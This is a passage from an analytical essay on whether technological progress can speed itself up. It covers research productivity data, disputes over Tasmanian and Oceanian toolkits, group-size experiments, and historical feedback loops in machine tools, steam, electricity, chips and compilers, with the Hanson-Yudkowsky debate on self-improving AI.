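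Another objection, made by Alston and Pardey (2022) in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, is that Bloom and colleagues divide each year's growth by the same year's research. Research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises productivity for many years but can also lose its value. A new wheat variety may take a decade to breed and another to spread, and pests may later adapt to it.

A constant delay between research and its results would change the level of research productivity more than its trend. If results take 20 years to arrive and effort grows by 4.3% a year, today's research effort is about 2.3 times the effort behind today's growth. The same correction applies to every earlier year, so the percentage decline stays the same. Delays matter more when effort or growth changes abruptly, as in cancer research, where research productivity rose and then fell within three decades.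 Lost knowledge also matters, because research that keeps a harvest from shrinking is useful even if measured growth is zero.

The decline in research productivity could also reflect less able recruits, if the most talented people were already doing research in 1930. In a 2024 study by Ekerdt and Wu, cited by Fort and colleagues, measured productivity falls for this reason as more people move into research, but only temporarily. Bloom and colleagues partly account for talent by measuring research spending relative to college graduates' earnings, since less able researchers should earn less and so add less to the total. This correction is imperfect because the average graduate may also have become less exceptional as more people went to college. They found similar results when they used national income per person instead of graduates' earnings.

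A fall in researchers' talent is very unlikely to explain all of the economy-wide decline in research productivity. For that, the average researcher in the 2000s would have to be about one forty-first as able as one in the 1930s. A smaller drop in ability could still explain part of the decline and make the estimated returns somewhat too low.

### Ideas or growth?

Bloom and colleagues use productivity growth to infer how many ideas researchers found. If something else held growth back, research would look less productive even with plenty of ideas. Fort and colleagues raised this possibility in 2025 when they found that patents per unit of research had risen. They released a revised study in 2026.

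Their records cover every American company with employees from 1977 to 2021, including those too small to be on a stock exchange. Patents per dollar of research fell among listed firms, the kind Bloom and colleagues studied, but rose across all firms. Manufacturers' share of breakthrough patents also dropped from 73% to 12%, so studies of manufacturing now miss most breakthroughs.

Fort and colleagues also estimated how a firm's patenting changes with its research spending. In the late 1970s, doubling spending was associated with about 20% more patents. By the 2010s, it was associated with about 39% more. These correlations don't prove that the spending led to the extra patents, and firms can patent more without inventing more. But if patents had become less valuable, the link between growth in a firm's patents and growth in its productivity should have weakened. Instead it held steady, and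 was strongest in the most recent years.

Fort and colleagues suggest that the part of firms' growth not explained by their own patents may have declined because firms now benefit less from one another's ideas. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a study of American manufacturing between 1976 and 2018, offers a related explanation. It found that research had become better at raising a firm's productivity, but that innovations also became obsolete faster. If one company's invention makes a rival's worthless, their combined gain is smaller than you would expect from looking at each company's research separately.

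These studies weaken the claim that ideas themselves are harder to find. They have less effect on estimates of returns for the whole economy, which measure how much productivity grew for a given rise in research effort, whatever the reason. But the reason matters greatly for predictions. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that if Bloom and colleagues are right, large numbers of AI researchers are exactly what the economy needs. If ideas are already plentiful and something else limits growth, more researchers could produce many more inventions but raise output much less.

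### Disruptive papers and patents

Other researchers have studied whether discoveries have become less important on average. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published a study in *Nature* of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They scored each one by what later authors cited. The score rises towards 1 if later papers cite a discovery but not the older work it built on, which suggests that the discovery replaced that work. It falls towards −1 if they cite both, which suggests that the discovery extended the older work.

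Suppose six later papers cite only the discovery, two cite both it and its sources, and two cite only the sources. The score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4.

Park, Leahey and Funk found that the average disruptiveness score of papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field they examined, and that the average for patents fell by roughly 80 to 90% between 1980 and 2010. They suggested that scientists and inventors now rely on a narrower range of earlier work, which is consistent with the burden of knowledge.

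In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues objected that missing data had produced the decline. If a database lists no references for a paper, later papers can't share any of them, so the paper scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Such gaps are more common in older records. If complete records averaged 0.05 in both periods, but 30% of older records and 2% of newer ones lacked references, the overall average would fall from about 0.34 to 0.07 without any change in science.

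Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a substantial decline remains after removing these papers. Alexander Petersen and colleagues have raised a separate problem, that reference lists have grown longer, which makes later authors more likely to cite both a discovery and its sources. The exchange did not settle how much of the decline is real.

Even if the average paper really has become less disruptive, the total number of disruptive papers may not have fallen. At 4.1% a year, the number of papers grows nearly 14-fold in 65 years. If the share of disruptive papers fell by 93% over the same period, scientists would still publish about as many disruptive ones each year as before. Park, Leahey and Funk found that the number of highly disruptive papers and patents had stayed fairly stable. This is consistent with both linear and exponential progress, as are the expert ratings that Chollet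 relies on.

### When progress supplies the researchers

Falling research productivity is strong evidence against progress that accelerates without adding researchers. In almost every case that Bloom and colleagues studied, β is above zero, so a fixed group of researchers could not even maintain exponential growth. Their published article reaches the same conclusion as the working paper.

But the calculation holds research effort fixed, and progress can also change the amount of effort. Suppose that a 1% rise in technology leads to m per cent more research effort. The feedback exponent is then 1 − β + λ·m, and growth accelerates when

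(λ/β) × m > 1

Research productivity can fall throughout such an acceleration. If λ is 1, β is 0.5 and m is 0.8, the exponent is 1.3. By the time technology has risen 16-fold, the percentage growth each researcher produces has fallen to a quarter of its initial level, but the number of researchers has risen more than ninefold, so technology's growth rate has more than doubled.

In Kremer's farming example, m is 2 because doubling technology eventually feeds four times as many people. With the whole economy's modern returns of 0.3, even that loop would not accelerate, since 0.3 × 2 is 0.6, which is below 1. If the loop did drive the acceleration of population before the 1960s, returns must have been above 0.5 for much of that time. Ideas may have been easier to find then, or the modern American figures may be a poor guide to farming societies.

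In a modern economy, m is probably much smaller. Higher productivity raises research budgets, but it also raises researchers' pay, so a richer country can't hire more researchers unless its population grows or people move into research from other work. Both happened in the United States, where research effort grew by 4.3% a year after the 1930s while productivity grew by about 1.5%. But a country can't move people into research indefinitely.

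Machine researchers would remove this obstacle, because their cost would not have to rise with national income. In AI software, m could be close to 1, so acceleration would depend mainly on the returns in software.

High returns are not enough for acceleration, as chips show. Their returns of 5 are far above the threshold for machine researchers, but a chip with twice as many transistors does not double the work of the people who design the next one. For progress to accelerate, each doubling of density would have to raise effective research effort by more than 14%. Between 1971 and 2014, effort rose by almost exactly that much per doubling, so the pace stayed constant. Bloom and colleagues think that growing demand for information technology paid for the extra research. If better chips had created all that demand, the feedback exponent would have been almost exactly 1, which is enough for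 steady exponential growth but not for acceleration.

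## Isolated populations, laboratory groups and interrupted networks

Research effort and technology both grew for most of the past century, so their history alone can't show how much extra people, or better contact between them, sped up invention. A stronger test compares groups that differ in size or contact for reasons unrelated to their technology. Rising seas created such groups at the end of the last ice age, researchers have created them in laboratories, and wars have cut scientists off from one another.

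### Lands separated by rising seas

Around 10,000 BC, melting ice flooded the land bridges and almost ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. Kremer (1993) used this separation to test his loop between food and people. If all the regions began with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors, so they should have advanced faster and become more densely populated.

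| Region | Land area, million km² | People per km² around 1500 | Prediction of Kremer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | – |

In 1500, the order of five regions by technology matched their order by land area. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had farms, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even some of the Australians' tools. Flinders Island ranks last because its people had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If land area were unrelated to technology, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24 for the four regions that still had people and 1 in 120 for all five.

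These odds overstate the evidence, because the regions also differed in other ways. A larger area tends to have more wild species that people can domesticate. Jared Diamond later pointed out that 13 of the 14 large mammals domesticated in ancient times came from Eurasia. That advantage in farming could have put the Old World first even if the number of inventors made no difference.

The model also gets the sizes wrong. To match the Old World's density in 1500, Kremer had to assume that each extra billion people added 3.35 percentage points to annual population growth, about six times as much as on von Foerster's curve. At that rate, the Old World's population of 407 million would have been growing by 1.4% a year in 1500 and would have become infinite within about 75 years. Even then, the model gives the Americas less than a sixth of their actual density. Kremer suggests that poor data and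 differences in land may explain part of the mismatch, but accepts that his equation for research may be too simple. The ranking is some evidence that larger populations produce better technology, but it doesn't support the exact hyperbola.

### How a small population could lose skills

Tasmania has attracted the most attention because its people may have lost technology as well as falling behind. Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* describes their isolation as the longest in human history. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, reports that when Europeans arrived, the whole Tasmanian toolkit had about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had almost all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers and several kinds of net. At one Tasmanian site, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago and fifteen for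 every bone tool from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago.

Henrich explains such losses with a model of imperfect copying. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person from the generation before. Most people end up worse than their teacher, but a few do better through luck or experiment. With more learners, the best of them is likely to be better. The average level of skill changes in each generation by

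−c + v·(0.577 + ln N)

Here N is the number of learners, c is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, v is how much the copies vary, and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose c is 8 and v is 1 for a difficult skill. With 4,000 learners, average skill rises by about 0.9 points per generation, but with 1,000 it falls by about 0.5. It takes roughly 1,700 learners to keep average skill steady. An easier skill, with c equal to 7, improves in both cases. Henrich proposes that isolation reduced the number of learners in Tasmania, so the most difficult skills decayed while simpler ones, such as making stone tools, continued to improve.

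Even if the model is right, it implies a weaker feedback loop than Kremer's. Each doubling of the population adds the same fixed amount, 0.69·v, to the improvement per generation, whereas in Kremer's model it doubles the growth rate of technology. If a point of skill is a fixed percentage improvement in technology, and population follows technology as in Kremer's loop, growth is double-exponential, so the growth rate keeps rising but without reaching a singularity. If a point is a fixed absolute improvement, growth is slower than exponential.

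### The dispute over Tasmania

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, rejected both the model and its application to Tasmania. They argued that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents. In simulations where everyone copies a parent or the majority, larger populations are no more skilled than smaller ones.

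Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the 2004 paper had already considered learning from parents. If people sometimes copy the best person and otherwise copy a parent, skill changes more slowly, but the number of learners needed to sustain it stays the same. They also cited field studies in which people learn first from their parents and later from experts. Among the Aka of central Africa, for example, most people say they learned from a parent, yet young men learn to hunt elephants from great hunters. This answer is convincing because the model requires only a little learning from experts.

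The critics have a better case on the archaeology. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only kind of artefact that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and they were easy to make. It only took breaking a long bone and rubbing the end against a rough surface. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, seaworthy bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which were all more difficult. Henrich's model predicts that difficult skills disappear first, so the loss of an easy one is poor evidence for it.

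Tasmania's small toolkit still needs an explanation, even if its people never had most of the missing tools. Henrich compares them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, who hunted similar animals in a colder climate but had bows, seal nets and bone-tipped arrows. There were at least twice as many Fuegians, and they kept in contact with larger groups to the north. This comparison makes climate a less likely explanation, but two places are too few to separate the effects of population and contact from those of other differences.

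In their reply, Henrich and colleagues deferred discussion of Tasmania to a separate paper and argued that little in the theory depends on the Tasmanian case. They pointed to Tonga, where a weaving technique that had impressed Captain Cook's expedition disappeared after European contact. Weavers have since begun to reconstruct it from a tattered museum specimen. The example shows that people can lose a valuable skill, although the loss here followed new contact rather than isolation.

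### Fishing tools in Oceania

Islands allow a fairer test because there are many of them and the sea limits contact between them. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten island societies around the time of early European contact. They counted the kinds of tools and the working parts in each. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one part and a baited crab trap as 16.

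Larger populations had more tools, and more complicated ones. Malekula's 1,100 people had 13 kinds of tools, while Hawaii's 275,000 had 71. Between the two, each doubling of the population goes with about 24% more kinds of tools. Some theories predict a much stronger relationship. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* (2017) presents a model in which the number of tools rises with the square of the population, or with its fourth power when people invent by combining existing tools. Even the square would give Hawaii 62,500 times as many tools as Malekula.

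The direction of causation is also uncertain. A larger population may invent more fishing tools, but better tools can also feed more people. Kremer's loop includes both effects, so a correlation at a single date can't show how strong either one is. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* argues that neither the Oceanian nor the Tasmanian data support Henrich's model.

Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one other possible cause of technological complexity. Two of them, including the one on Oceania, supported an effect of population size. In four of the others, only environmental risk was related to complexity. People who face a high risk of running out of food may need more specialised tools, even if their population is small.

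Henrich and colleagues object that most of these studies counted the wrong population. In their theory, the relevant number is how many people share information, which can be far more than a census of one group records. If a band of 100 people regularly meets 20 other bands of the same size, its members can learn from 2,000 outsiders. The objection is reasonable, but until someone measures contact directly, it also protects the theory from unfavourable results.

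The evidence for a link between population size and technology is more favourable among societies that produce their own food. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* covers 40 such societies and finds that population size accounts for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% in the total number of tool parts. Accounting for the risk of food shortages didn't change the result. Among hunter-gatherers, however, that risk has usually been the better predictor, according to *Expanding the causal menu* (2024).

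Vaesen and colleagues suggest that specialisation could explain the link between population and technology in larger societies. A town can support a full-time blacksmith, who gets more practice than a farmer who occasionally works metal. If so, Henrich's explanation is wrong, but population growth would still improve technology. Self-acceleration depends more on the strength of that effect than on whether it comes from copying or specialisation.

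### Group size in the laboratory

Researchers can choose the size of each group in an experiment, so better technology can't be why one group is larger. In a 2013 study in *Nature* by Maxime Derex and colleagues, groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people played a computer game. Players first watched demonstrations of how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, which earned more if made well. They then made their own tools over several rounds and could learn from others in their group. Larger groups preserved more of what they had seen, improved it more often and were more likely to keep making both tools. Small groups often stopped making the net and lost the ability to make it.

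A year later Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues tested how the number of teachers affects skill. In their first experiment, people reproduced a picture with unfamiliar image-editing software, then passed on what they had learned to the next "generation" of participants. Over ten generations, those who could learn from five people in the previous generation got steadily better, while those who could learn from only one didn't improve. The second experiment began with people trained to tie complicated knots. Skill declined in both conditions, but faster when each learner had one teacher. By the last generation of both experiments, everyone with five teachers did better than everyone with one.

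Having more people to learn from doesn't always help. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019) describes an experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four earlier participants. Of these three groups, only those who saw one participant's work made planes that flew further over the generations, and the improvement was no greater than when people practised alone. Those who saw more planes had better designs to copy, but may have had too much information to remember.

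These experiments show that group size can affect how well people preserve and improve a skill. They are less informative about discovery at the frontier, because in most of them the researchers already knew what a good solution looked like. Going from two players to 16 is also very different from going from one million researchers to eight million. None of the experiments tests a full feedback loop, since a group that made better nets didn't gain new members.

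### Groups that stay partly apart

In 2016 Derex and Robert Boyd found a case in which groups did not do best when everyone could see everything. Players in their computer game mixed ingredients to make a medicine. They could improve it along more than one path, and the best medicines combined results from different paths.

In fully connected groups, players copied whoever was doing best, so they soon followed the same path and stopped exploring alternatives. Groups of the same size that were split into subgroups with limited contact tried a wider range of solutions, then combined them when members learned of each other's work. These groups developed complex medicines that no fully connected group produced.

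This result supports one version of the claim that knowledge needs a varied ecosystem. Many researchers aren't enough if they all follow the same promising idea, because recombination needs different ideas. The result also suggests that thousands of copies of one AI system that shared every result might explore less than we would expect from their number. But the experiment gives weaker support to Chollet's view that a single AI system could not improve itself much, because its operators could divide the copies into separate teams that compare results later.

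The advantage of partial separation depends on the problem. Derex and Boyd chose a game that rewards combining different paths. If there is only one good path, separate teams mostly repeat each other's work. Completely isolated groups can't combine their ideas. In the simpler version of the model in *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, where the number of tools rises with the square of the population, splitting a population into two isolated halves leaves each half with a quarter as many tools as the whole population had.

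### When scientists lost contact

The First World War provides a test with real scientists, because it interrupted the exchange of journals and visits between the two sides. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues until 1926. In a 2018 study, Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger found that after 1914 scientists cited recent foreign work less, and the titles of papers from the two sides became less similar.

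The war also harmed science in other ways, such as by taking researchers away from their laboratories. The study therefore compared scientists whose fields had relied on leading research from abroad with those whose fields had relied on leading research from home. After 1914, the first group's output fell relative to the second's on three measures: papers in top journals, work that earned Nobel nominations, and new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The decline was twice as large for scientists who had depended on the top 1% of research as for those who had depended on the top 3%.

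This is good evidence that existing discoveries help people make new ones, and that the best discoveries help most. But the study measures only the damage from losing access to other people's work, so we can't tell from it whether this help is strong enough to put p above 1.

The death of a leading scientist also interrupts a network. In 2010 Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found that when an eminent life scientist died unexpectedly, their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by a lasting 5 to 8%. But Azoulay and two co-authors later found that outsiders then published more in the dead scientist's field, drew on different earlier work and were especially likely to write highly cited papers. As in Derex and Boyd's game, close contact seems to help people inside a network but sometimes keeps other ideas out.

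### Falling birth rates and ideas that cross borders

Recent evidence on birth rates seems to contradict the claim that more people mean faster progress. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) found that countries with lower birth rates later had faster growth in output per working-age adult. According to NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026), one fewer birth per 100 people in 1950 was associated with about 26% higher output per adult in 2020, and a similar difference in birth rates was associated with about 16% more productivity growth over 30 years. Across 722 local labour markets in the United States, wages grew faster where birth rates had been lower.

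Acemoglu and colleagues think a shortage of young workers encourages businesses to develop and use labour-saving machines. Countries with lower birth rates had more patents for such technology. They also used differences in deaths during the Second World War, and concluded that the effect came from a lack of young people rather than from a smaller population as such.

The economist Noah Smith doubts that low birth rates caused the faster growth. The result for countries mostly loses statistical significance when the researchers account for differences such as education and urbanisation, although NBER describes it as robust. Smith also doubts the American result, because people, money and ideas move easily between cities. Talented workers may have moved to Boston and San Francisco after 1970 for reasons unrelated to birth rates there in 1940. He cites other studies that found slower growth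 in places with ageing populations or low fertility.

Even if Acemoglu and colleagues are right, their result is compatible with Kremer's. Output per adult can rise while total output stays the same, as when a country has 20% fewer workers and each produces 25% more. They found no statistically significant link between birth rates and total output, though Smith notes that the estimate is too imprecise to rule one out. A country can also raise its productivity without adding to the world's stock of ideas, by buying robots invented elsewhere.

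Because ideas cross borders, any comparison between countries can understate how much the number of inventors matters. Suppose ten countries have different numbers of inventors but adopt one another's inventions within a year. Their technology would be almost the same, so a comparison would show no effect from the number of inventors. But if every country lost half its inventors, progress could slow in all of them together, and the comparison would still show no effect. Kremer used world totals in his main test because inventions such as iron tools had time to spread between regions.

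Falling birth rates could reduce the number of potential inventors in most of the world at once. Weil (2026), in *How Much Would Continued Low Fertility Affect the US Standard of Living?*, expects low fertility to reduce American living standards overall, after including the effect of a smaller population on technological progress. Past data are a poor guide to very low fertility. Smith quotes the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, who calculates that a population with 1.56 children per woman would keep about 40% of its people after a century, while one with 0.75 would keep 3.5%.

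## Tools that helped to make better tools

Progress can speed itself up through better tools as well as through more inventors. A few technologies have been used directly in their own production. Lathes cut the parts of better lathes, steam engines drained the mines that supplied their coal, electric motors drove the factories that built them, and engineers design computers on computers. Historians can follow the feedback loop in these cases step by step and see what else it needed.

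### Machine tools

Machine tools are powered machines that shape metal, such as lathes and drills. Around 1800 the English engineer Henry Maudslay built lathes in which a long screw moved the cutter steadily along a turning piece of metal. These lathes could cut new screws, including the long screws for more lathes.

A lathe with an uneven guide screw cuts the same unevenness into every screw, so copying alone did not make the next lathe more precise. Mechanics had to remove the errors through careful handwork and better measurement. To make a flat surface, for example, they rubbed three metal plates together in pairs and scraped away the high spots. They needed three because two plates can fit each other perfectly while one bulges and the other is hollow, but three fit in every pairing only if all of them are flat. Machines built on such surfaces then reproduced the precision cheaply in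 thousands of parts.

Nathan Rosenberg, in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (1963), explained how the industry spread such skills. Makers of guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars sold different products, but they all needed to drill, mill and grind metal, a similarity he called *technological convergence*. A toolmaker who solved a problem for one industry could sell the solution to the others. In 1862, for example, Brown & Sharpe built a milling machine to cut the spiral grooves in a musket maker's drills, and other industries soon used it. Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned about the machine tool industry*, emphasises the shared knowledge that competing toolmakers built up this way. Thomson, in *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States*, adds that many types of firms invented and sold machine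 tools. The loop therefore ran through much of manufacturing, and no single workshop could have sustained it.

Nobody knows how much each generation of machine tools sped up the making of the next. McDougall (1966), in *Machine Tool Output, 1861–1910*, found the American records so poor that even the industry's output is hard to reconstruct. There is a rough figure for one step, a new steel for cutting tools that its inventors demonstrated in Paris in 1900. It let lathes cut metal two to four times as fast, but existing lathes could not withstand the strain, so toolmakers had to redesign the rest of the machine before customers got the full benefit. Rosenberg's *The Direction of Technological Change* argues that industrial societies solve only a small fraction of the problems they could solve. Imbalances like this one help determine which problems people work on next. Machine tools kept improving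 for more than a century, but the surviving records cannot show whether the pace increased.

### Steam engines

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen's steam engine began pumping water out of a coal mine in the English Midlands. The engine helped produce its own fuel by letting miners reach deeper coal, though they still cut it by hand. Britain mined roughly 3 million tons in 1700, 15 million in 1800, 62 million in 1850 and 287 million in 1913. Annual growth rose from about 1.6% in the eighteenth century to 2.9% between 1800 and 1850, then eased to 2.5% between 1850 and 1913, after which output declined. Pumping engines were not the only cause of the acceleration, since canals and railways made coal cheaper to transport and ironworks and households wanted more of it.

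Steam engines improved steadily and then more slowly. Newcomen's early engines turned about 0.5% of the coal's energy into useful work. James Watt's engines reached about 2.5% in the 1770s, and the best pumping engines in Cornwall reached about 10% in the 1830s. Efficiency therefore grew by a little over 2% a year for more than a century. A further fourfold gain, to about 40% in large modern power stations, took well over a century, and no engine can exceed 100%.

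Watt's engine also depended on an advance from outside the loop. It needed an accurately round cylinder, which the ironmaster John Wilkinson could bore because he had developed a machine for making cannon. The later savings in Cornwall came from copper and tin mines, which had the most efficient engines because their owners had to ship in expensive coal. Owners of coal mines had less reason to save fuel, since they could burn coal too poor to sell.

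### Electric motors and the delay before they paid off

Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and power stations were running in New York and London by 1881, according to History News Network. Yet in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) reports that in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Neither share reached half until the 1920s, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

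Factories had to change before electric motors could help them much. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned every machine through shafts and belts, so builders stacked the floors around it. Owners who switched to electricity often replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the belts. The bigger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them spread the work over one floor and arrange the machines in the order of the work. But replacing a factory that still worked was usually unprofitable, so many owners waited until the old one wore out.

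American manufacturing productivity grew by more than 5% a year in the 1920s. David attributed about half of the acceleration since the previous decade to electric motors. The faster growth did not last, because a factory could switch to them only once. Electric motors must also have helped the factories that made motors and generators, but the productivity figures do not separate that effect from the general gain.

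Economists call inventions with many uses *general-purpose technologies*. Slow adoption of these technologies weakens any feedback that depends on them. Suppose a new technology doubles the productivity of every factory that adopts it. Productivity grows by an average of less than 2% a year if all the factories take 40 years to adopt it, and by about 7% a year if they take ten.

Computers may have contributed to growth sooner than earlier technologies did. *Computers, Growth, and Google* cites a calculation by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts that information technology contributed more to American growth over 25 years than steam had over a comparable period, and at least as much as electricity. David (1989) himself warned against taking the comparison between computers and electricity too literally. A laboratory can also start using the tools it builds immediately, without waiting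 for anyone else to rebuild a factory.

### Computers that design computers

Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and engineers drew its layout by hand. By 2013 the largest desktop processors had more than two billion, and Yudkowsky (2013) acknowledges in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that engineers could no longer design them without computers. Design software greatly sped up the drawing and checking of circuits, but progress also needed new factories, better materials and the 18-fold increase in research effort that Bloom and colleagues measured. With all of these, transistor density grew at a steady percentage rate.

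A forum post, *The Curve of Capability*, suggests why the software did not make progress accelerate. It claims that each generation of computers takes twice as much computing power to design as the last. If so, faster computers only keep the design time constant, even if engineers depend on them completely. The same happens in Solomonoff's toy model when every doubling requires twice as much thought.

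In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future, but none of the knowledge behind them. He guesses that chips would double in power every 17 months instead of every 18, or every 19 if the engineers had ten-year-old computers. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate the newest chips on such old machines. Yudkowsky replied that Intel could connect many of them, and admitted that he did not know how the company worked.

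Computers that double in power every 18 months become about 100 times as powerful in ten years, so his guess implies that each doubling speeds up chip progress by less than 1%. Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that chip progress would accelerate only if each doubling sped it up by more than 14%. Even if the commenter is right that the old machines would have stopped progress entirely, extra computing power could still add little, because factories and human ingenuity would limit the pace.

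### Compilers and Chiang's argument

A *compiler* translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a computer can execute. IBM's Fortran compiler, released in 1957, took about 18 person-years to write. By the 1980s, better programming tools had made the job so much easier that students could write a simple compiler in a one-term course. Compilers' effect on the speed of finished programs grew much more slowly. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting estimated that 36 years of compiler research had made typical programs about four times as fast, a gain of about 4% a year.

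The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in a 2021 essay for the *New Yorker* that self-compiling software shows no sign of runaway improvement. Suppose a compiler makes programs run twice as fast. If programmers use it on its own code, the new copy will do its work in half the time. But the new copy contains the same methods, so repeating the process produces an identical program. Programmers who build the GNU compiler check that the last two copies match, because a difference would reveal a mistake.

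Yudkowsky accepts this example. He compares the compiler to someone who buys a bond for $10,000 and spends the $500 interest every year. That person's income rises once and then stays the same, whereas the income of someone who reinvests the interest grows exponentially. The compiler cannot reinvest its extra speed because it does not invent new ways to make programs faster.

AI might supply that missing step. *AI Won't Eat Compilers* (2025) reports that researchers already use language models to find ways to improve code, and suggests that models combined with software for checking proofs might find new improvements automatically. Chiang's example is therefore weak evidence about a system that can invent. Proebsting's estimate is a better reason for caution, since human inventors also found only modest gains in this field.

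Chiang attributes self-improvement to civilisation as a whole rather than to individuals. *Until Its Time Comes* mostly agrees, and Chollet takes a similar position.

### Engelbart's tools for improving tools

In 2008 Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated self-improving AI in blog posts, which MIRI published in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that develops tools that improve one another and keeps them secret until it can dominate most industries. He accepted that groups of tools sometimes improve together very quickly. But he argued that such bursts usually end soon, and that at most three in history had substantially changed the world's growth rate.

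Hanson's closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer best known for the mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to help people solve problems, including how to build better computer tools. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, he first tested the idea on his own research team. The team built NLS, which the Computer History Museum describes as essentially one big system. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals.

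Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. Hanson saw little sign that the team's tools had made it radically more productive, even at improving those tools. He concluded that making a useful tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

The later spread of the mouse and hypertext fits this explanation, since a whole industry developed them further. But Hanson does not measure the team's productivity, and the team lost its funding, so it is hard to know how far a longer effort would have gone. His example shows that a head start in tools need not lead to dominance, but it is weaker evidence about how fast such tools could improve with steady support.

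Yudkowsky gave a different explanation. Engelbart's software made it easier to write and edit text, but most of research is thinking of something worth writing. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold the share of work his tools could help with, an expected gain of 20% would shrink to 2%. His team also got most of its technology from others. If a team creates only 1% of the progress it uses, making that team 50% more productive speeds up overall progress by just 0.5%.

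### The brain that stayed fixed

Yudkowsky's general reply to these precedents is that people could use their discoveries to build better tools, but not better brains. They could not speed up their neurons or redesign the way they thought, whereas an AI system might be able to make such changes to itself.

He illustrates the difference with engineers whose minds run as software on the chips they design. As in Solomonoff's toy model, each doubling then takes half as long as the last, so if the first takes 18 months, speed becomes infinite after 36 months. He does not expect this to happen literally. If the engineers reached a problem that needed ten years of work, they would still have to do all of it, only at their new speed.

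Hanson distrusted this kind of reasoning because it relies on quantities nobody has measured, such as how hard it is to improve chips. He preferred to extend patterns from economic history. Yudkowsky replied with an argument from the economist Robert Lucas, who warned in 1976 that an observed pattern can break when the behaviour behind it changes. Moore's law describes what human engineers achieved in a year. If the engineers became a million times faster, it would be odd to expect their next chip to take as long.

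This reply is convincing up to a point, but the 36-month total is right only if every doubling takes the same amount of work. Bloom and colleagues' figures for chips imply that each doubling takes about 14% more work than the last, which would lengthen the total only to about 42 months. If each doubling took about ten times as much work as the last, as their figures for the whole American economy imply, each would take roughly five times as long as the one before, even though the engineers kept getting faster.

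Physical work would also limit the pace. An advanced chip spends about three months in the factory, so no round could be shorter than that unless the factory sped up too. Yudkowsky accounts for this by giving his imaginary engineers faster robots and sensors. Without that equipment, the steps that had not sped up would limit how fast the whole process could go.

Human thinking as a whole also changed in the past. Brains kept the same basic design, but there were more of them, and more people learned to read and calculate. Yudkowsky expects faster, larger or better-designed minds to matter more than additional ones. He argues that no number of chimpanzees could do a human scientist's work. This supports the view that design matters, but it does not show how much a further improvement would add.

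AI therefore avoids the limits of these earlier tools only to the extent that it takes over the thinking that people still had to do. An AI system that writes code while people choose the experiments and judge the results has much the same limits as Engelbart's software.

### The trouble with choosing cases

People can find a precedent for almost any conclusion. Kurzweil compares the arrival of advanced AI with Moore's law, while Hanson compares it with farming and industry. Yudkowsky mentions someone who compared it with prophecies of a new world, which have always failed. He calls such disputes "reference class tennis" and thinks each precedent reveals something about a different kind of growth. He would rather look for causes that could explain them all, though he concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

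The four technologies here are also famous because they succeeded. Rosenberg, in *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, observes that innovating firms have historically had high failure rates. Tools that never became good enough to help make their successors rarely appear in such histories. To estimate how often these loops accelerate, historians would need to select technologies by a rule that doesn't depend on whether they succeeded.

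The successful cases are also linked. A machine for boring cannon made Watt's engine practical, steam engines drove machine tools, machine tools shaped the parts of electric motors, and electricity powers the factories that make chips. So a loop that levelled off in one technology could still have helped speed up progress in the next.

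## AI research as a measured case

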